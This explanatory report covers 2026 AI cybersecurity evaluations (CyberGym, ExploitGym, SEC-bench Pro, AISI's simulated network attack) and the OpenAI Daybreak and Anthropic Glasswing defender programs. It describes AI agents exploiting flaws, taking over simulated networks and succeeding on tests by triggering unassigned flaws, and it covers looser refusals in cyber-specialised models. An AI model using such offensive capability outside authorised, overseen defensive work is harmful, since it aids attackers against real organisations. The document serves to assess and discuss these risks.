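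| Benchmark | The agent's task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a written description | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger a flaw in a given part of a very large program | 63.1% | 69.8% |

The last column doesn't apply to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI didn't intend to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 column is therefore the better guide to the capabilities customers had during Daybreak's first six weeks, whatever their access level.

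OpenAI didn't state the time limit, computing budget or harness behind the June scores. The researchers' own results show how much these matter.

### Reproducing a reported flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that Google's fuzzing service found in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an AI agent receives the unpatched code and a short description, which usually gives the flaw's type and approximate location. The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It can try as many inputs as it likes on the unpatched program and learn from the results.

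The researchers run the agent's input on the program before and after the patch. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't. Many memory errors have no visible effect, so the researchers build both versions with sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it misuses memory.

This resembles the work of a maintainer who has received a credible report without a proof of concept. According to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their own 2025 tests, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of the flaws, far below GPT-5.5's 81.8%.

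Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). Sometimes the description concerned a different flaw from the one on record. More often, the "fixed" version still contained a flaw that matched the description, so an agent could trigger the right flaw but fail the task because both versions crashed.

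Agents can also pass by accident. Ding and Wu examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which passed 85.3% of the tasks. One task was to trigger a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on the screen, reads a certain kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. It passed only because the newer version happened to include an unrelated repair there. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the model's passes had triggered the wrong flaw, and found too little evidence to judge another 10. Without those 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%. They relied on an AI model for many of these judgments and didn't validate them independently, so the lower score is an estimate.

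Ding and Wu didn't examine OpenAI's runs. But GPT-5.5-Cyber passed about 57 more CyberGym tasks than GPT-5.5, which is fewer than the 89 that GLM-5.3 seems to have passed by triggering the wrong flaw. Such a small lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5-Cyber is better at reproducing the flaw described in a report.

### From a crash to a break-in

ExploitGym measures whether an agent can go from crashing a program to taking it over, which is much harder. The agent receives the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run its own code with privileges it shouldn't have, and prove it by retrieving a secret value, called a flag, that it couldn't otherwise read.

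*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The researchers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the academic members developed the design and methods. A defender might do the same work to decide which reported flaws to patch first, while an attacker would do it to break in.

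GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks, or 13.4%, with two hours for each. OpenAI's figure of 25.95% would be about 233 tasks, almost twice as many. A longer time limit might explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks.

Looser grading probably wouldn't explain it all. An exploit counted as a success only if it used the flaw the agent had been given, which a second AI agent checked by reading the record of the attempt. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw, and counting those would raise its score only to 23.4%. The 90 are still evidence of skill, since agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. Occasionally an agent decided that its assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

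Wang and colleagues ran these tests with standard defenses switched off. One places a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. Another confines V8's memory errors to a restricted area. When the researchers switched the defenses on and repeated the 120 tasks GPT-5.5 had solved, it succeeded on only 21. OpenAI later wrote that another benchmark was harder than ExploitGym because more protections stayed on, which suggests that OpenAI's own ExploitGym scores also came from weakened targets. The 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that the model could exploit a flaw in an ordinary, well-configured system.

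GPT-5.5-Cyber nonetheless made its largest gain on this benchmark, about 122 tasks. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, but OpenAI didn't say how much each contributed. In the researchers' run, the older GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even though OpenAI had switched off its outer filters.

### Searching a large program with a hint

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what most people mean by finding vulnerabilities. It contains 344 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. Each program has millions of lines of code. The agent is told which part of the source code to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what sort of error to expect, but it doesn't get a description of the flaw. It has 90 minutes to find the flaw by reading the code and to write an input that triggers it, and it may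 not use a fuzzer.

This setup resembles an audit of a component that a team already suspects. GPT-5.5 solved 201 tasks (58.4%), including 77.4% of those in Linux, 47.6% in V8 and 44.2% in SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how an attacker reaches the flaw. A program makes requests directly to the Linux kernel, so the agent mainly has to find the right requests and their order. In a JavaScript engine such as V8 or SpiderMonkey, the agent must write code that steers the engine's compiler into an unusual state.

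OpenAI's score of 63.1% and the researchers' 58.4% may not cover the same tasks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI describes SEC-bench Pro as a test on large JavaScript engines. If its June scores also left out Linux, the researchers' comparable figure would be 45.9%, and OpenAI would have got a much higher score with the same model.

The time limit can also change the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks and solved 30.8% overall. On the tasks it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 in all three programs. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a company that needs an answer during a code review, but the results don't show which model would be better for a company that can leave an agent running all weekend.

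Scores also depend on how solutions are graded. Lee and colleagues run each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and an AI judge decides whether the intended flaw caused the crash. A strict rule like CyberGym's, which requires the input to crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one, would have rejected 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 correct solutions in Linux. In some of these cases, a related bug still crashed the patched kernel.

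### Attacking a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called "The Last Ones" that covers a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The agent explores the network, then exploits one weakness after another to move between machines until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

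The network has around 20 machines in four sections. It has common weaknesses, such as missing updates, bad settings and reused passwords. The nearest defensive equivalent is red teaming.

GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts before its release, according to OpenAI's system card. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a newer result of 3 in 10. The difference could be due to chance, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time.

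Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the stronger models were still making progress when they reached the limit. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, a success rate of one in ten could be enough for an attacker who can tolerate repeated failures.

A failed attack on a real company can alert the victim, but in the simulation it only wastes tokens, because there are no defenders watching the network, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore took GPT-5.5's success as a sign that it might be able to attack small, poorly defended companies without human help once it was inside their networks. The model couldn't complete a second simulation, built around an industrial control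 system.

### GPT-5.5 beside Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, took two of the same tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, two hours, standard defenses off | 120 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| The solved ExploitGym tasks, repeated with defenses on | 21 | 45 |
| The Last Ones, first results | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
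| The Last Ones, results from May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, with a newer version |

The test conditions on ExploitGym differed slightly between the two models. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Claude Code. Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude model judged its exploits, whereas GPT-5.5's exploits had two judges. In a comparison with human experts on 58 attempts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated flaw, and the OpenAI judge made no mistakes. That error rate is too small to explain Mythos Preview's lead.

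Mythos Preview was probably better than GPT-5.5 at carrying out attacks that spring. Its advantage was clearest against standard defenses, where it succeeded more than twice as often. In May it became the first model to complete AISI's industrial simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also did better on The Last Ones, but ten attempts per model are too few to measure the gap.

GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, the part of ExploitGym that the researchers consider the best sign of advanced skill. It exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, and 8 to 3 with defenses on. The models also solved different sets of tasks, with only 91 in common, so a defender with access to both could learn more by running both than by running only the one with the higher total.

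When given six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits with no clear plateau. Wang and colleagues didn't run the six-hour test on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's 25.95% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's two-hour result of 17.5%.

### What a score means for one codebase

GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, which gives the agent a description of a flaw that somebody has already found. SEC-bench Pro provides less information, but still specifies the type of flaw and the part of the code that contains it. The maintainers of the billing program don't know what types of flaws their code has or where they are, so they can't conclude from the CyberGym score that GPT-5.5 would find about four in five of them.

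Like the 92% that OpenAI reported for Aardvark, these scores don't reflect false reports. Every program in both benchmarks has a flaw, and in SEC-bench Pro an agent succeeds if it submits one working input, no matter how many bad ones it also submits.

A real search may be easier than the test in some respects. Lee and colleagues stopped after 90 minutes, but maintainers can let an agent work for days, give it a careful threat model and run it again after every change. A score could therefore overstate or understate what the agent would find in a particular project.

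The type of software matters even more. The flaws in CyberGym are all memory errors in C and C++ programs, and the other two benchmarks also lean heavily towards them. The missing ownership check on the invoice page causes no crash, so none of the three would include it. CVE-Bench, reported in OpenAI's system card, is a closer match because the model attacks web applications from outside without seeing their code. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on it than earlier models, but OpenAI used only 34 of its tasks, and OpenAI's experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward.

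None of the four tests includes writing a patch. ExploitGym and The Last Ones measure whether the agent breaks in, and the other two stop once it has triggered the flaw. OpenAI called the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber its strongest model for "finding and helping patch" vulnerabilities, but while it gave scores relevant to finding them, it gave none for patching.

Researchers have built tests that include repairing flaws. *SEC-bench* (2025), the predecessor of SEC-bench Pro, accepts a patch if the sanitizer no longer reports the error. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an agent must find a flaw, prove it and fix it. Its 920 tasks are drawn from codebases with a median of about 613,000 lines. OpenAI's June comparison did not include either test.

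The maintainers could learn more by giving the agent a version of the billing program from before last year's security fixes. They could then count how many of the known flaws it found, how many of its other reports were false, and how many of its patches they would have accepted. Recent flaws would make the fairest test, because the model might have memorized older fixes.

### The High and Critical thresholds

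OpenAI uses a different standard to decide how dangerous a model is: the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, and a model that crosses either one needs stronger safeguards.

A model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

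OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity capability as High but below Critical. The main evidence came from an internal test called VulnLMP, in which the model searched for new flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers. OpenAI gave it a large computing budget and supporting software that could pursue many leads at once. GPT-5.5 kept up its research for several days and found credible memory errors, some of which gave it partial control over the program, but it never produced a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI thought it was poor at judging which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into something useful.

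Tests on known flaws and weakened targets can't show whether a model is Critical, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro as "informational" and doesn't assign them to either threshold. GPT-5.5 also completed 14 of 15 simulated attacks that OpenAI ran itself, but it needed only one success in 16 trials to pass each one.

OpenAI's case for rating GPT-5.5 below Critical rested on the model's failure to produce an exploit. It is difficult to prove that a model can't do something, and a different harness or a larger budget might have produced one. Irregular, a firm that tested GPT-5.5 before its release, found that it solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average, so someone willing to keep trying could succeed where a single attempt failed.

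### How soon the results aged

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next general model, finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI still classed it as High. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape one of the defenses Wang and colleagues had switched off. Google fixed the problem, which is tracked as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI says the model also found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges.

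Special training didn't make GPT-5.6-Cyber better at everything. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI believes this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, which would be harder for a maintainer to act on.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. Less than five months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and reported that it couldn't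 produce exploits at that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of stored copies of the model among the new protections. In November, OpenAI followed Astra with the specialized GPT-6 Cyber.

Other developers were catching up with the older scores. In November, Ding and Wu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% on CyberGym, almost the same as GPT-5.5-Cyber's record from June, though the two tests may have used different harnesses and time limits. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its security tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

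The tests were also becoming too easy. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than that trend predicted. Even with a tight limit on tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. AISI is now building harder simulations, including some in which defenders fight back.

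## The security companies that build on Daybreak

Most of the firms that run the billing program will never apply for Trusted Access or compare benchmark scores. If OpenAI's models help them, it will probably be through a security product or service they already buy. OpenAI recruited security companies as partners from the start, and by September 2026 those partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models.

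### From eight companies to the Daybreak Defense Network

At launch, OpenAI said eight companies were already integrating its models under Trusted Access for Cyber. The Hacker News lists them as Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Akamai and Cloudflare run networks that sit between websites and their visitors. Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell firewalls and other tools that filter a company's traffic. CrowdStrike monitors customers' computers for break-ins, and Oracle sells databases and cloud computing.

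"Integrating" seems to have meant mostly internal work at that stage. In a statement OpenAI published four days before the launch, Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, talked about using such models to speed up Cisco's own investigations and software development. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* describes the partner program as a move beyond internal testing to products and services for customers.

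| Date in 2026 | Step | What partners could do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | OpenAI names eight companies at launch | Work with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access |
| 22 June | Daybreak Cyber Partner Program | Use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell |
| 10 August | OpenAI expands the program | Get Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work |
| 3 September | Partners in the Daybreak Defense Network announce more than 35 products and services | The same, under the group's later name |

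In June, OpenAI showed the logos of 28 partners, including every launch company except Oracle. The newcomers included large consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, which mostly sell services rather than software.

### Why customers don't get the model itself

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers two forms of partnership. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a tool, which uses it for a limited set of tasks and shows customers selected results. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. With a product integration, a firm running the billing program might see a note in its security dashboard explaining why one warning is urgent. With a managed service, it might get a report from a consultant who had tested its server.

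Customers cannot prompt the model directly in either form. OpenAI says this arrangement preserves the oversight that sensitive security work requires. It has vetted the partner but not the partner's thousands of customers, so an open chat window could let any of them ask for an exploit. The risk grew in August, when OpenAI gave partners GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses very few advanced requests. The partner's software and staff now have to stop many of the requests that an ordinary model would have refused. OpenAI says safeguards may include agreed testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work.

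The restriction also disadvantages honest customers. A firm that doubts a finding can't ask the model to explain it or try again, so it has to rely on whatever evidence the partner passes on.

### The security flywheel

OpenAI explains the purpose of the partnerships with what it calls a "security flywheel." Four kinds of work are supposed to reinforce one another, as they might for the invoice flaw:

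| Part of the flywheel | Who does it | Possible response to the invoice flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Research and patching | Researchers and maintainers | Report the flaw with a proof of concept and advice on the patch |
| Supply-chain checks | Makers of tools that inspect the outside code in a product | Stop the accounting company from shipping the old billing program inside its own product |
| Detection | Companies that monitor computers and logs | Notice one account opening thousands of invoices in numerical order |
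| Network blocking | Companies that filter web traffic | Limit how many invoices an account can request until the firm installs the patch |

OpenAI expects GPT-5.5 to help with each part. It can trace a flaw to its cause, inspect changes in outside code, draft the rules that trigger alerts, and review firewall settings. Work on one part can also help with another. The detection company can use a good proof of concept to see what an attack looks like, and the network company can use it to test its block.

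Events may not follow the order of the table. A network company can block an attack before anyone has detected one, and sometimes before the public knows about the flaw.

Supply-chain checks have the fewest visible results so far. In May, OpenAI said that Snyk, Gen Digital, Semgrep and Socket could help it test this work, citing a recent compromise of the software package axios. None of the four was among the partners OpenAI showed in June or the 16 companies whose uses it now describes on the network's page, though they may work with OpenAI on other terms. The supply-chain work on that page is by Cisco and Tenable, which inspect add-ons for AI agents before a customer trusts them.

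### Blocking an attack before the patch

CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw that OpenAI used to compare its access levels, also shows what a network company can do. The flaw was rated 10 out of 10 for severity because a specially written request could make an unpatched server run an attacker's code.

Cloudflare operates a web application firewall (WAF), which inspects each request before passing it to a customer's website. Security partners privately warned Cloudflare about the flaw, and at 17:00 GMT on 2 December 2025, hours before the official advisory, it switched on a rule to block the attack for both free and paying customers (Cloudflare, 2025). A small firm whose website ran an old version of React behind this firewall could therefore be protected before it had heard of the problem. Cloudflare saw no attempted attacks between the rule's release and the advisory.

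It still urged customers to update React immediately. Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* more bluntly told the company's hosting customers not to rely on its firewall for full protection. The rule recognizes the attack but doesn't fix the flaw, so an attacker may get through by writing the request differently. Vercel paid 116 researchers more than $1 million in total to look for ways around its firewall, and updated it 20 times in 48 hours as they reported new techniques. The company later concluded that the firewall had been extraordinarily effective. It was judging its own product, but it could check the firewall's performance against data from a second layer of defense on the servers themselves.

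Firewall rules work less well against the invoice flaw because a thief's request for invoice 1042 looks the same as the owner's, whereas the React attack needed an unusual request. A firewall could slow down an account that requested hundreds of invoices, but it would probably miss a customer who changed one digit of the invoice number.

This defense predated Daybreak, but a model could save time in writing the rule. According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), a finished rule reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds, but the company traditionally aimed to produce one within 12 hours of a new proof of concept. Cloudflare now considers that too slow, because an attacker can have a model keep rewriting a request until it gets past the firewall. TrendAI, another partner, uses OpenAI's models to study published patches and warn its customers sooner.

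### Deciding what to fix first

Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use OpenAI's models to help customers decide which of their many security problems are urgent. Each company adds information that isn't in the source code.

Cloudflare adds data on live traffic. In *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer whose scanner has just reported 4,000 vulnerabilities, 78 of them critical. Cloudflare can see which of the affected pages people visit, whether anyone has been probing them, and which firewall rules already protect them.

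Its new service first takes a snapshot of this traffic. An agent maps each web address to the code that handles it, and other agents search that code for flaws. The service rates each flaw from the source code, and can raise the rating if the page is busy or under attack. Traffic can't prove that a flaw exists, so every finding needs evidence in the code. If the billing program's invoice page had a thousand visitors an hour and one of them was trying invoice numbers one after another, the missing ownership check would move towards the top of the list. A flaw in a rarely visited administrator page could be just as dangerous, which is a good reason to use traffic only to raise ratings.

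For each finding, the service recommends a patch and, where the evidence supports one, a narrow firewall rule to reduce the risk while developers review the patch. The model can't apply either. Cloudflare tests proposed rules against artificial requests, has its staff validate the output, and passes it to the customer, who decides what to do. Customers can authorize Cloudflare to deploy the firewall rules for them. The company has reason to be careful with patches, since some that an AI coding assistant wrote for Cloudflare's own software fixed the original bug but broke something else.

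CrowdStrike's Falcon Cloud Security Risk Triage works on cloud systems, the servers and storage that companies rent. OpenAI says that its cyber models assess risks and advise on repairs within the product. If a firm accidentally made two storage folders public, one with its logos and the other with its customers' bills, a simple scanner might report the same mistake twice, although only the second is urgent. Neither company has explained how the models assess such risks or how often they are wrong.

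CrowdStrike (2026) is introducing the more powerful GPT-5.6-Cyber in its Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service, where its experts oversee the work, before expanding its use across the Falcon platform. It runs the model in its own harness, and The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* gives some evidence that the harness could matter a great deal. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models as attackers on a live network, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, but with an attack harness it roughly matched the leader's 80. However, the outlet noted that nobody had published such a test of defense.

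Unit 42, the consulting team at Palo Alto Networks, uses the models to test whether an attacker could move from one weakness to the next inside a customer's systems. For example, a leaked password might open a forgotten test server that still has access to the billing database. Neither problem looks critical alone, but together they expose every invoice, and fixing either one blocks this route. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Unit 42 gets the models through Daybreak, whose Red tier covers this kind of penetration testing.

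Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) reports that 36% of the exposures the company identified in early work match no known CVE. The service also looks for leaked passwords and bad settings, which don't normally get CVE numbers however long people have known about them, so the 36% isn't a count of zero-days. The company didn't give the number of exposures or customers, or say which models found the exposures. The figure does support the narrower claim that a firm that only checks its software against the CVE catalogue will miss many of its problems.

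### What customers can use

A partner's announcement can mean anything from an intention to a service that customers already use. By autumn 2026, the companies that had given some detail were at different stages:

| Company | Use of OpenAI's models | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Adding business context to security incidents | Joined to "evaluate ways" to use the models; OpenAI now lists this use but no release date |
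| Cisco | Checking add-ons for AI agents | Being validated |
| Cloudflare | Finding and ranking flaws in customers' code | Early access by invitation, starting with one application per customer |
| CrowdStrike | Assessing risks and attack paths | Expert-led service for approved uses, with wider use in Falcon to follow |
| Palo Alto Networks | Testing attack paths | Part of a service for customers |

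Cisco's progress shows that an announced integration can take months to become a product. In May, OpenAI listed Cisco among the companies integrating its models. In August, a Cisco executive said the company was "exploring how to integrate" them with its platforms and services, and on its page, OpenAI still says that Cisco "is validating" them. The total of more than 35 products and services is therefore a poor measure of how many customers have anything new, although months of testing may well be prudent for a security product.

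Measured results are even scarcer. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike published none with their announcements, and Palo Alto Networks' 36% figure describes the problems it found and doesn't measure whether customers became safer. Cloudflare could test its ranking by checking whether attackers later targeted its top-ranked flaws more often than those a conventional scanner rated critical. Partners could also publish the share of findings that customers confirmed, as the maintainers did in the ENISA and CERT-EU review.

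Most of the 16 uses OpenAI describes involve investigating threats or deciding which ones matter, and only Cloudflare's entry mentions proposing patches. These products may reduce the number of warnings a security team has to read, but they do less to relieve the bottleneck in patching.

### Reach and dependence

The best argument for working through vendors is that they already protect many organizations. Cloudflare says it sees roughly a fifth of the web. If a model helps the company write a better firewall rule, a school with a free account can benefit without applying to OpenAI, hiring anyone or reading a report.

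That argument applies more to shared defenses than to the new services. Cloudflare offers its Daybreak service only to selected Managed Defense customers, and OpenAI describes the 35 products and services as for enterprises. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it remains a "huge, open question" how much such programs will help organizations with fewer resources. She was discussing Anthropic's program, but the same doubt applies to OpenAI's. OpenAI is also trying to reach public bodies through MS-ISAC, which shares threat information with thousands of US public organizations. A pilot combines access to Daybreak with training and hands-on help, though Help Net Security notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organizations are in the initial group.

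A vendor that can protect millions of sites in seconds can also break them just as quickly. On 5 December 2025, three days after its first React rule, Cloudflare was enlarging the part of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from attack. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that updates every server almost at once. This triggered an old programming error, and for about 25 minutes Cloudflare returned errors to customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage was not caused by an attack.

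Partners in turn depend on OpenAI, which decides who gets a model and when to retire it. Palo Alto Networks limits this dependence with a harness that can send each task to any of several developers' models. It says different models find different vulnerabilities, so using several should also improve the results. Ji questions whether OpenAI and Anthropic should set the terms of cybersecurity partnerships and choose whom to invite, which could disrupt existing arrangements between governments and companies.

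Customers also have to let more outsiders see their code. When Cloudflare investigates an application, it sends prompts containing parts of the customer's code and traffic data to OpenAI's servers. It first removes what the investigation doesn't need and applies any redaction rules set for that customer. It also logs each tool call. Sanderson and colleagues don't say how long OpenAI keeps the prompts. Parizo, the analyst who expects a flood of patches, told TechTarget that an AI system's access to a company's software creates new third-party risks. Harold Booth of NIST, the US standards agency, recommended giving such systems only the access they need and isolating them to limit the damage they could do. A firm that bought services from three partners would have to check those limits for each one, even if they all used the same OpenAI model.

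Nearly all the praise for these partnerships comes from companies that profit from them. OpenAI's announcements quote executives at Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, SentinelOne and Snyk, all of which sell security products or services. CrowdStrike also benefits because the same deal lets it sell software that monitors OpenAI's Codex agents for unauthorized behavior. The companies' statements mostly describe what the models could do and include no results that an outsider could check, though the companies know their customers' systems well and may be right about the models.

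### Partners that also belong to Project Glasswing

At least five of Daybreak's eight launch companies also take part in Anthropic's program. Anthropic named Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners in April. *Advancing Collective Defense with Project Glasswing* (Maudsley, 2026) announced Akamai's participation on 11 May, the day OpenAI launched Daybreak. Cloudflare has written about testing Anthropic's model on its own code through the program. Okta, which joined OpenAI's partners in June, is probably in both programs too. Anthropic didn't publish the names of the organizations it added that month, but SecurityWeek cites a Financial Times report that Okta was one of them.

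CrowdStrike announced deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day in September. Hours after expanding its partnership with OpenAI, it said Anthropic's customers would be able to buy its Falcon platform with money they had already committed to spend with Anthropic. For customers of a security vendor that works with both developers, the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic may matter less than how well the vendor uses their models. The overlap also makes it harder to attribute improvements in such a vendor's products to Daybreak, unless the vendor says which model it used.

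## Daybreak and Project Glasswing compared

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, almost five weeks before OpenAI launched Daybreak. Several security companies joined both programs, but the developers started with different policies on who should have a model that can also help attackers. Anthropic gave its most capable model to only about 50 organizations, while OpenAI sold ordinary GPT-5.5 to anyone and vetted customers who wanted fewer refusals.

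### How Glasswing worked at launch

Anthropic named itself and 11 other organizations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organizations could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source projects.

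Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Before the launch, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of these flaws, and written many of the exploits, without human guidance. The company decided not to release the model generally until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

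Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million per organization if divided evenly. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, which could use that money, unlike the credits, to pay people for their time.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview, withheld from general release | GPT-5.5, on general sale, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview |
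| Access | About 50 organizations chosen by Anthropic | Anyone for default GPT-5.5; approved defenders for the two upper levels |
| Price per million tokens | $25 for input and $125 for output, once the credits run out | $5 for input and $30 for output with GPT-5.5; price of a requested scan undisclosed |
| Funding | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | $1 billion in subsidized access, from September |
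| Tools | The model; from May, a scanning harness and a threat-model builder on request | Codex Security, as a cloud service and a plugin |
| Published results | Thousands of serious flaws found by launch, over 10,000 by 22 May | Over 3,000 fixed flaws that Codex Security had "contributed to" by April |

At these prices, Mythos Preview costs between four and five times as much per token as GPT-5.5.

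OpenAI put its security products under the Daybreak name, while Anthropic sells Claude Security, its equivalent of Codex Security, separately from Glasswing. Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests patches. At first it used only models that Anthropic had already released to the public, so a company outside Glasswing could buy it.

### The case for restricting the model

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview depends first on the model being much more dangerous than those already on sale. The main objection is that attackers could find plenty of flaws without it. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were less able than Mythos Preview to exploit them. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers only its extra ability. That ability still mattered, because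 Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many exploits as GPT-5.5 in the tests with standard defenses switched on.

Anthropic also argued that no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Anthropic lacked a safeguard precise enough to stop attackers without also stopping defenders, but a developer can still protect a model by blocking more requests if it accepts that many legitimate ones will fail. Anthropic did this in June with Claude Fable 5, a widely available version that blocked security work with possible offensive uses. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected.

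The selected organizations also need enough time to use their head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By the shorter estimate, defenders had until December. Under the disclosure rules of the time, a maintainer could take 90 days to write a patch, and users then had to install it. A few months is enough to fix the worst flaws in a browser that updates itself, but probably not in industrial equipment that owners rarely switch off.

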